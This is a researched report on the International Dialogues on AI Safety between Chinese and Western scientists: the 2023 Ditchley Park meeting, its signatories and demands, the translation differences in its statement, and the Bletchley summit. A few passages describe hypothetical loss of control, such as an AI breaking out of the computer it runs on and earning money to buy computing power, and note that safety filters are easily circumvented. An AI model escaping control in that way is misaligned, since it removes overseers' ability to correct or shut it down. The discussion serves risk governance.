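# Britain as a venue for talks between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme AI risks

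## What is a Track II dialogue, and why would Chinese and Western AI scientists hold one?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings where senior artificial intelligence (AI) scientists from China and the West discuss how the most powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and what governments and companies should do to prevent one. The scientists have met five times: at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, in October 2023; in Beijing and Venice in 2024; in Shanghai in 2025; and at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. A non-profit organisation, the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), now runs the series. Participants attend as individuals and sign a non-binding joint statement.

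Over the same years the British government had its own dealings with China on AI safety, starting with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. These are easy to confuse with the scientists' meetings. The scientists first met at Ditchley, shortly before the summit, but *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's essay on the Venice meeting, places that first meeting at Bletchley Park.

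### Three tracks

Specialists in diplomacy classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, governments talk to governments. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a Track I dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in *Urgent* (2026).

In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials attend in a personal capacity alongside private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that lasted from 2004 to 2019. Two research institutes ran it in turn, and think-tank experts, retired officials and serving military officers took part.

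Track II dialogues include no serving officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 for "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that might help to resolve their conflict. One Track II dialogue, on AI and national security, has run for at least seven years; R. David Edelman, a participant, discussed it in *From Geneva*, a July 2026 Brookings podcast.

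IDAIS fits that definition, though less neatly on the Chinese side, because a Chinese scientist attending in a personal capacity can still be much closer to the state than a Western one. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections than the Americans. They pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is funded by the central and municipal governments and is also one of China's leading developers of AI models.

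### What counts as an extreme risk

The dialogues deal with extreme risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Such harm could come from misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The statement from the Venice meeting, which Gardels reprints, mentions both and warns that they "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Guest and colleagues describe more concretely how a system could become hard to control. It might break out of the computer it runs on and earn money to pay for its own computing power.

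This scope excludes biased decisions, lost jobs and copyright disputes, although these are more likely than extreme risks and in many cases already happening. Guest and colleagues defend a narrow agenda because participants who tried to cover every harm from AI would have time only to skim each one. They also prefer discussing accidents to discussing military uses, because accidents could hurt everyone, while talking about military uses encourages rivalry. In practice, military uses are hard to exclude, because the same AI cyberattack would be misuse if a criminal carried it out and statecraft if a government did.

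### Why scientists, and why unofficially

China and the United States are among the leaders in building powerful AI, and their relationship is so strained that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise by itself. Guest and colleagues see this as the main reason to bring the two countries' experts together. They also think technical questions suit such a meeting, because these questions tend to have right answers that people can work towards together, which is less often true of political ones.

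Official talks, the alternative to Track II, have been intermittent. The US and Chinese governments held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to a new round only in May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* for the *South China Morning Post*. The IDAIS scientists met three times in between. Chow also reported former American officials' argument that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument appeals to people who have no interest in cooperation for its own sake, but it also gives each side a reason to suspect the other's motives for attending.

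### From a meeting to a policy

People without authority can change policy only through people who have it. For a meeting like the one at Ditchley, this takes four steps.

Participants start by learning what the other side believes, and most usefully whether it would match their caution. If American developers assume that Chinese developers will never slow down for safety, and the Chinese assume the same of the Americans, neither has much reason to be careful. Hearing the other country's leading scientists describe the same fear weakens that assumption. Guest and colleagues retell a case from Peter Jones, a practitioner of Track II talks, in which two delegations each thought their own side's politics messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to move. The deadlock broke when Jones pointed out that they had the same picture of each other.

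A Track II dialogue can fail if people cannot speak freely or if listeners do not know how to interpret what they hear. A Chinese professor who expresses worry about losing control of AI might be giving a personal view or a ministry's. Translation can also cause confusion, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security".

The participants then agree a joint statement and sign it. A private conversation helps only those who were there, but a signed statement can show ministers in both capitals that respected scientists from both countries share a concern. Vague wording can attract more signatures, but it leaves officials with very little to act on. Guest and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts on what AI companies should do, in which 98% agreed with each of the five most popular measures. The researchers who ran it suspected that their abstract wording had produced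 some of the agreement.

Next the participants brief officials at home. Practitioners call this "transfer", and *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, gives examples such as confidential briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles. But officials may not want to listen. According to *the future of track two diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), some of them picture "meddlesome amateurs" who get in the way of real diplomacy and may lead the other side to think a government has changed its position. In an interview for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a practitioner said officials dealing with the Middle East were becoming more willing to take ideas from such talks, but that sceptics remained. Participants can also overestimate one another's influence. If a scientist's employer does the opposite of what the scientist said at the table, the others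 may feel deceived, even though the scientist never had much say in the decision.

Finally, the unofficial group can supply ideas and contacts when governments negotiate. The standard example is the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of Track II talks before officials took over. But official talks may never happen, or may have a different agenda. If officials do adopt an idea from the scientists, they have no particular reason to say where it came from.

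Each step depends on the one before. If each had an even chance of succeeding once the previous one had, a meeting would have about one chance in sixteen of completing all four. These odds are invented, and partial success may still be worth something, but the example shows why supporters of Track II talk about patience and low cost. This report considers how far IDAIS has got along this route after setting out its statements and the governments' actions.

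### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of IDAIS, including Gardels, usually cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs as a precedent. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed as the last public act of his life. It warned that the hydrogen bomb put humanity in danger and asked scientists from East and West to meet. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist working in Britain who had left the American atomic bomb project on moral grounds, chaired the launch. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave the conferences their name.

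Pugwash kept close ties to Britain. Rotblat was its secretary-general until 1973, its central office was in London, and a British committee formed at the first conference became the British Pugwash Group. The conferences followed the Chatham House Rule, named after a London institute, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organisers also arranged banquets, picnics and concerts, and kept small rooms free for impromptu conversations.

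British Pugwash (2025) claims a share of the credit for many agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The claims vary in strength. For the test ban, it cites a 1962 meeting at which American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record seismic activity remotely. The meeting may have helped the mood of the negotiations, but its best-known idea was suited to detecting underground tests, which the 1963 treaty still allowed.

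The ABM case is better because a named person changed his mind. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964 that his country should have defences against ballistic missiles. He later wrote that another Pugwash meeting that year had privately persuaded him of the opposite. In 1969 he opposed missile defences publicly at home, at a conference in Sochi, and a month later the Soviet and American governments opened the talks that produced the treaty. It remains unclear whether the Soviet government would have changed its position without him.

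Outside assessments of Pugwash's influence range from favourable to lukewarm. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded a review of the historical literature and thought it made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced politics towards cooperation and disarmament. The review quoted people close to the test-ban and ABM negotiations who credited the conferences directly. It also reported that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons, though he may have been being polite. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organisation, describe its "modest impact on world politics".

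The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, explain why nobody can settle whether Pugwash influenced the treaties. Its participants deliberately worked by word of mouth and wrote little down, and many of the government papers that might show their influence remain secret. A rival explanation is that the thaw after Stalin's death in 1953 made both the conferences and the treaties possible. Kraft and Sachse prefer to look beyond influence in this narrow sense, and suggest that the organisation's long life is itself a sign that governments found it useful.

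Communist governments chose the scientists they sent to Pugwash meetings for political reliability, briefed them beforehand and debriefed them afterwards. Western participants could criticise their governments freely, but officials often distrusted them. The Soviet scientists therefore had more access to their government than the Western ones did, but much less freedom to speak. The leaders of Pugwash knew this and treated the Soviet scientists' closeness to the Kremlin as an asset, since it gave the West another way to communicate with Moscow. By the early 1960s Western governments were sending people of their own, such as Henry Kissinger and the British scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman.

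Funding problems hurt Pugwash as much as politics did. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference, but his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made him a liability, and Pugwash struggled to replace him. Its American group thought it needed $50,000 for 1963 (roughly $500,000 today), and in most years it had about half that. Pugwash was very cheap if it helped bring about even one treaty.

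Two differences weaken the comparison with AI. Chinese scientists had relatively little involvement in Pugwash, so the precedent is mainly a Soviet one. And in 1963 governments owned the weapons, so a scientist who convinced a government had convinced the owner, whereas private companies build much of today's most capable AI. Gardels accepts that these companies' billions and national security worries have moved control to "the most ambitious and least cautious", but hopes that the moral weight of disinterested scientists can correct this. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.

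### A manual for organisers

Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Fynn Heide published their study on 31 October 2023, the same day that the Ditchley scientists released their statement. Guest and Aird worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Heide at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Heide also helped to organise the Ditchley meeting, so the study is best read as an account of how people close to the talks thought they should work, not as a test of whether they did.

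Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is thin. A non-systematic search for past events that resembled safety dialogues found three: Pugwash; the Asilomar conference of 1975, at which biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering; and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. Asilomar is a poor match for talks between rivals, because 86 of its 139 participants came from American institutions and only five from the Soviet Union. Guest and colleagues also used handbooks for Track II talks, most of which concern violent conflict, often between groups within one country. For the rest they relied on their own judgement, and they admitted to limited experience of safety dialogues. Nobody had measured what such a dialogue achieves, so their recommendations amount to informed advice.

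They want participants with technical backgrounds who have good connections to the institutions that need persuading and who will look beyond official positions. They lean towards inviting third countries, so that the event feels less like a contest between two sides. But among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India is the only third country that is not a clear American ally, so each British, Canadian or Japanese guest may make the event look more one-sided to the Chinese participants.

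They recommend the Chatham House Rule for what people say, but are unsure whether to publish who came, because names give a statement weight but can expose participants to attack at home. They suggest naming some participants and saying openly that other names have been withheld.

The agenda should feel like joint research rather than a negotiation. When the full group gets stuck, a smaller one may do better; Jones imagined Indian and Pakistani submariners finding common ground that their colleagues could not. Guest and colleagues also suggest policies to discuss, including government licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before a company releases a model, and registers of who owns large clusters of AI chips. They suggest publishing a summary afterwards, but expect most of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. That is plausible,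 and it means most of the effect would not be publicly visible.

They would hold the meeting on neutral ground that participants can reach without visa trouble, and they name Singapore and Switzerland as examples.

The study also describes three ways a dialogue could do harm. One is that discussing catastrophe could convince participants of how powerful AI will become and make them keener to build it. The three researchers behind the study say they have repeatedly seen this reaction among people in policy and research. They suggest that the chair keep discussion on safety and away from military uses, which seems a modest remedy when talking about catastrophe is itself what causes the reaction.

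Participants also risk losing standing at home if critics accuse them of consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. Pugwash had this problem in America, where President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Organisers can reply that rivals have often talked about shared dangers, make clear that participants speak only for themselves, and invite other countries and people of varied political views.

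The third danger is that scientists discussing safety give away methods for building stronger systems. Guest and colleagues propose rules against sharing technical details, careful selection of guests and a focus on concepts. They also consider leaving out researchers who work at the frontier, but that would exclude some of the people best placed to act on the dialogue's conclusions. They think the danger is easy to overstate, since a researcher who wants to share a method can already publish it.

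### The two British hosts

The Ditchley Foundation is a charity that runs private conferences at Ditchley Park. Sir David Wills founded it in 1958 to strengthen relations between Britain and the United States, and it has since widened its guest list and subjects. Guests eat, walk and stay the night together in a secluded house, which suits the informal contact that Jones and the Pugwash organisers both valued. However, its Anglo-American origins mean it is not obviously neutral ground for Chinese guests.

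The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is Britain's national academy of sciences. Its Fellows elect new Fellows. It appointed a secretary for foreign correspondence in 1723, some sixty years before the British government had a Foreign Secretary. Rotblat became a Fellow in 1995, the year he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

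## What happened at Ditchley Park in October 2023, and what did the scientists ask for?

The first dialogue ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose dean helped to convene the meeting. English-language sources are less exact. The organisers' press release of 31 October, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), gives the date only as "earlier this month". The events list in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, on the website of the American non-profit FAR AI, dates the meeting to 31 October, which is when the organisers published the scientists' joint statement, eleven days after the meeting ended.

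The location has also caused confusion. Gardels mixed up Ditchley and Bletchley, an easy mistake because the names are so alike, and the organisers added another name by labelling the text "IDAIS-Oxford".

### Conveners and organisers

Four scientists, none of whom worked in Britain, convened the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua, had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell, a British-born professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and founded the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Ya-Qin Zhang, the dean of Tsinghua AIR, had been president of Baidu, the Chinese search company.

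FAR AI did most of the practical work. It "organized and facilitated" the event in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). It was an unlikely diplomatic host because it was fifteen months old and had about a dozen staff, who mostly did technical research, such as finding weaknesses in Go programs that could beat any human. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) lists the dialogue under "field building", next to a workshop for 140 machine-learning researchers in New Orleans.

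Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk developed the dialogue with FAR AI, and Heide was the press contact. They then founded SAIF, which began in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR AI, meaning that FAR AI received the project's money and took legal responsibility for it. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that SAIF had become independent, with FAR AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board.

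In *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024*, the Ditchley Foundation's trustees credited Ditchley with convening global experts, "notably from the US and China", to prepare for the government's summit. FAR AI described a broader purpose that included preventing outcomes as bad as human extinction. The joint press release mentioned "worst-case outcomes" but did not include extinction in describing the meeting's aims. Each organisation was probably writing for its own supporters.

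The charity's other work that year would have made a cautious Chinese guest hesitate. In April 2023 it had worked with the US National Security Council on a meeting about controlling investment in Chinese technology. In July the director of the Central Intelligence Agency gave the charity's annual lecture and described competition with a rising China. Four senior scientists from Chinese institutions still came in October, though there is no public record of who declined.

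The main house had 23 bedrooms by then, enough for nearly all of the "more than 20" experts whom Tsinghua AIR counted. The foundation holds its conferences under a "Ditchley Rule", similar to the Chatham House Rule, which the Ditchley Foundation's *Transforming democracy* (2024) set out for a conference three months after the October event. The rule may not have applied in that form in October, because the event was a collaboration and not one of the foundation's own conferences. The organisers' releases contain the statement and a few remarks from the conveners, but do not describe how the discussions went or what the participants disagreed about.

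### Who paid

The organisers do not name a funder in any of their accounts of the meeting. Open Philanthropy's page *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000 for FAR AI in December 2022. The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, signed the Ditchley statement, also lists general support for FAR AI on its *2023 grants* page. Recipients decide how to spend general support, so these grants may or may not have helped pay for the meeting.

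The Ditchley Foundation lists the University of California, Berkeley, where CHAI is based, among its donors for the year to March 2024. The donation may have been for the dialogue, but the foundation does not state its purpose, and the same list includes Microsoft, General Motors and Deutsche Bank. The foundation may also have paid part of the cost itself, since it gives guests at its residential events free board and lodging in return for their time.

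The funders of the later dialogues are easier to identify. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page shows $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513. Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to seek non-partisan money, so that neither the American nor the Chinese side would suspect bias. All the identifiable money is American, and most of it comes from donors who already worried about AI risk, which a sceptical official in Beijing could cite as evidence of bias.

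### The nineteen signatories

| Place of work | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | Stuart Russell and Dawn Song (Berkeley), Ed Felten (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Max Tegmark (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), Adam Gleave (FAR AI) |
| China | 4 | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), HongJiang Zhang (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) |
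| Britain | 4 | Sana Khareghani (King's College London), Elizabeth Seger and Fynn Heide (Centre for the Governance of AI), Yang-Hui He (London Institute for Mathematical Sciences) |
| Canada | 3 | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Roger Grosse and Gillian Hadfield (Toronto) |
| Switzerland | 1 | Xin Chen (ETH Zurich) |
| France | 1 | Karine Perset (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, OECD) |

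Twelve of the nineteen worked at universities, and about fourteen had a technical background, as Guest and colleagues recommended. Perset was the closest to an official, since the OECD is an organisation of governments. The press release leaves her post blank.

Britain's four signatories were a former official, two policy researchers and a mathematical physicist. Khareghani had run the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, so she knew the department the scientists hoped to influence. None of the four was known mainly for machine learning research, although Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, has its headquarters in London.

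The four signatories who worked in China were senior. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese report identifies Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as members of China's national academies of science and engineering. It names eight signatories, including all four who worked in China, and replaces the rest with an ellipsis. Tsinghua evidently saw the statement as worth publicising in China. The four were also part of the state's research system, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what private Chinese companies would accept.

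No signatory listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. The closest to a developer was HongJiang Zhang, whose academy trains large models. The lack of AI companies is a serious gap, because most of the demands would fall on them. People from Chinese AI companies signed at the next meeting, in Beijing. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also first signed there. Nobody from India, Japan, Africa or Latin America signed at Ditchley.

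More than 20 experts attended the Ditchley meeting, but only "some participants" signed the statement, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the English version of its report. The press release attributes the statement to the attendees in general. The statement has nineteen signatures, so at least two attendees did not sign. They may have disagreed with the text, lacked an employer's permission or attended only to observe.

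### What they asked for

The statement is about 500 words long. The scientists first warn that people can easily get round the safety filters on current models, that terrorists may soon be able to use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems may escape human control. Even "aligned" systems, which do what their designers intend, could weaken existing institutions. The scientists concluded that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades".

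The first is mandatory registration. Anyone who created, sold or used a model above "a certain capability threshold" would have to tell the government, which would otherwise learn about a new model when its developer chose to announce it. The scientists did not set the threshold, and one based on capability is hard to apply to the creation of a model, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Governments usually base thresholds on computation instead, which is easy to count in advance. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed the day before the statement came out, required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But computation becomes a poor guide once developers learn to get the same capability with less of it.

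Registration would also cover "open-source copies and derivatives". Anyone can download an open model, modify it and pass it on, so the register would have to track thousands of small changes made by people the original developer has never met. The scientists did not explain who would have to register a copy. Taken literally, the word "use" might include an individual at home, though the scientists probably had businesses in mind. Other experts thought controls like these were the wrong approach altogether. On the same day Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published an open letter defending open models. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton.

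The scientists also asked governments to monitor large-scale data centres and track AI incidents. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place and a lot of power, so data centres are among the few parts of AI development that a state can physically find. A government could require their owners to report how many chips they have and who rents them. But the statement does not define "large-scale" or "incident", and it leaves each government to monitor its own territory. Neither the United States nor China would learn from this what was happening in the other's data centres. Rivals relying on each other's restraint would need some way to check it, and the scientists did not propose one at Ditchley.

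Independent auditors would examine developers' information security and the safety of their models. Security matters because a trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it gets the full model without the developer's access restrictions. The scientists did not discuss who would license the auditors, how much access the auditors would have, or what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

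The statement pairs the audits with a less familiar requirement, that developers give the authorities predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. This is a clever idea because it tests how well a company understands what it built, and a wrong prediction would reveal a lack of understanding even if the system did nothing dangerous. To work, the predictions would have to be specific and made before the tests, but the statement requires neither.

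The strongest demand is that governments define red lines, things no AI system may do, and that any system that crosses one be shut down at once, along with every copy. The Ditchley text contains no specific red lines, and the scientists did not draw up a list until the following March, in Beijing. Even with a list, someone would have to notice a violation and have the power to act on it. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

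To be able to shut down "all copies" of a dangerous system, a government would have to forbid the open release of any model that might cross a red line. The scientists did not say this explicitly, and it may be the most contentious implication of their statement. They also wanted the shutdown to be "rapid and safe", which could be hard if a hospital or a power grid had come to depend on the system.

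Developers would have to show regulators that their systems would not cross the red lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training too. Normally a regulator has to find a fault before it can stop a product, but here the developer would have to provide the proof first, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot prove that a system will never show it, and in 2023 there was no accepted method for proving that. The statement leaves the standard of proof to "regulators' satisfaction", which could mean a brief questionnaire or a test no system could pass.

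The conveners seem to have had different versions of the requirement in mind. In the press release, Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying", which is earlier than the statement requires. Russell added that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Applied strictly in 2023, Russell's version would probably have stopped frontier development, because no developer could have demonstrated safety. The signatories did not call for a moratorium, and some might not have signed a statement that did.

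Finally, the scientists wanted leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Unlike the audits, the developers' commitment would be voluntary, and its size would depend on what counted as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do harm but also much easier to sell, so a company could meet most of the target by relabelling work it already did. For a government, "the same proportion" presumably means a third of its own AI research budget, though the wording is ambiguous.

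Most of these demands had come out of Western policy research. Several resemble policies suggested by Guest and colleagues, who credited their main plan to two papers that leading researchers had published earlier in 2023. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which all four conveners and others had put online the week before, also included the one-third figure. The meeting's main contribution was that senior Chinese scientists signed a specific list of demands.

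### The English and Chinese texts

The organisers published the statement in English and Chinese and did not specify which version prevails. Most of the Chinese follows the English closely, but the differences below could affect what a reader thinks the scientists agreed to.

| English text | Chinese text | Literal translation of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety is "a global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | "a common interest of the whole world" |
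| AI "may pose" an existential risk | 将…构成 | "will pose" |
| developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须…证明…以获得监管机构的批准 | "must prove … in order to obtain the regulators' approval" |
| "existing institutions" | 现有的社会机制 | "existing social mechanisms" |
| "demonstrably aligned" | 明确地…相对齐 | "clearly aligned" |
| "appropriate norms and values" | 社会规范与价值观 | "social norms and values" |
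| "unacceptable risks" | 不可容忍的风险 | "intolerable risks" |

The line about regulators matters most. The English version could describe a system in which a developer presents its evidence and a regulator steps in only if it objects. The Chinese version describes a permit system, in which the developer must prove its case and get approval. Chinese readers already knew a similar system, because rules in force since August 2023 required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment. The Chinese version also appears to cover fewer models. In the English, the requirement before deployment can be read as applying to every model, and the requirement during training as applying only to the most advanced. In the Chinese, both requirements apply only to the most advanced models.

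"Public good" is an economics term for something that everyone can use without using it up and that nobody can easily be kept from using, such as clean air or a lighthouse. Markets supply too little of such things because the people who pay for them cannot charge everyone who benefits, so the phrase implies a case for public funding. "Common interest" is warmer and vaguer. The same sentence in the Chinese text still includes the call for public and private investment, but without the economic reasoning behind it.

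Chinese has a standard term for a global public good, 全球公共产品, and Tsinghua AIR used it in the headline of its report on the Venice meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). By then, either the translators had found the right term or the signatories had come to care about it.

The change from "may" to "will" makes the Chinese text more alarming, though less than it first appears, because the claim is still that there will be a risk, not that the catastrophe will happen. The change looks deliberate, since the same paragraph uses the ordinary Chinese word for "may" (可能) three times, about terrorists, loss of control and weakened institutions.

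The other differences are smaller. Disrupting "social mechanisms" is milder than disrupting institutions, which might include a government. "Clearly aligned" leaves out the requirement that someone be able to demonstrate the alignment. The last row can be checked against Tsinghua AIR's own English report, which translated the Chinese back as "intolerable risks". "Intolerable" is at most slightly stronger than "unacceptable", and the difference doesn't matter here.

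These changes are weak evidence of political motives. Hurried translation between two technical vocabularies would produce the same pattern, and the changes do not all favour one side. A Chinese official who wanted a weaker text would hardly have added "must" and "approval".

### How people read it

Press coverage was thin, and some of it was wrong. Both language versions of the statement asked developers to spend one third of their research budgets on safety, but one news report that week gave the figure as 30 per cent. For a company with an annual research budget of $3 billion, the difference would be $100 million. The same report said the scientists had called for an international regulatory body, when they had asked for "an international coordination process", which could be as modest as regular meetings between officials. It also described the Chinese signatories as attending the summit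 at Bletchley Park, which may have encouraged others to confuse the two events.

The report noted that the Ditchley scientists put existential risk first. Biden's executive order also dealt with algorithmic discrimination and the effects of AI on jobs, and the European Union's proposed AI Act concentrated on rights such as privacy. The press found it unusual that prominent Chinese scientists had agreed to put existential risk first.

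The statement came out on 31 October, which was late for influencing the summit. That same day, the UK government last updated *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its summary of the views it had gathered beforehand from business, civil society and academics. Participants could, however, have briefed officials privately in the eleven days after the meeting.

Nineteen people signed the statement, which was not binding on anyone, including them. AGORA, an American archive of AI laws and policies, lists it in *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* (2023) as "enacted" by a multinational initiative, which makes it sound more official than it was.

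The following May, all four conveners were among 25 scientists who published another set of policy priorities in the journal *Science*, just before the second government summit, in Seoul. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement, their co-author Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer, urged government leaders to move on from "vague proposals". When the scientists left Ditchley, however, they had not yet defined their own threshold, red lines or standard of proof.

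## How did the scientists' demands compare with what governments agreed at Bletchley Park?

The governments at Bletchley Park shared the scientists' worry about catastrophe but adopted almost none of their demands. The British government opened its AI Safety Summit there twelve days after the scientists left Ditchley. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

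### The dispute over China's invitation

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that Britain had invited China. The timing was awkward because MPs were arguing about alleged Chinese spying in the House of Commons. Cleverly argued that the government could not protect the public from AI if it excluded a leading AI country, HuffPost UK reported.

The loudest objections came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative Party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". A week before the summit, Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation, and she posted the letter on X, according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. In the letter, quoted in Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023), Truss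 wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people, and that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. Similar concerns had led ministers to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G phone network, and she thought those concerns should have guided the guest list too. She wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at the summit. She wanted Britain to work with its allies, as Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted.

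Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted he couldn't be certain China would turn up. Some critics of Beijing agreed with him. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line, called the invitation "broadly good news" but warned that China might look at what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

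Truss's point about broken promises would be a strong argument against a treaty with China. It was weaker against this summit. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the Declaration as a political commitment, and it contained few promises specific enough to break. Her point about national security was harder to answer. The government seems to have partly accepted it, since by 26 October it was already planning to leave China out of part of the second day.

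### Who came from China

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented the Chinese government and shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, also sent people. Concordia AI described the delegation in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*.

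Wu called for stronger management of AI's risks, for AI to stay under human control, and for developing countries to have more say. These points came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi had announced on 18 October, the day the Ditchley meeting began, so the Chinese government's support for human control of AI did not result from that meeting.

Wu's position on open models conflicted with the scientists'. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) that Wu had defended the open release of AI models. The day before, four senior scientists from Chinese institutions had published a demand that governments register open models and be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous one. Drexel also interpreted Wu's remark that all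 nations had the right to develop and use AI as a complaint about American export controls. The United States had tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips to China two weeks earlier.

The UK government's list of attendees names only organisations, so it does not show which of the Ditchley scientists went to Bletchley. Ten of the nineteen signatories worked or studied at organisations on the list, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and both researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The only Chinese academic institution listed was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yi Zeng worked. Neither Tsinghua nor the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was listed. This casts some doubt on the press report that several Chinese signatories were attending, although they could have come with the government delegation.

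### What China did on the second day

On 2 November a smaller group agreed to work together on testing new AI models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The countries were the G7 group of rich democracies plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, Alibaba and Tencent were not on the list.

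Wu did not appear in the official photograph or at any public event that day, and Britain did not list China among the participants. The next day his ministry announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry referred questions about his absence from public events to the British, who declined to discuss individual countries. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. Reuters also suggested that protocol might have played a part, since Wu was junior to the others.

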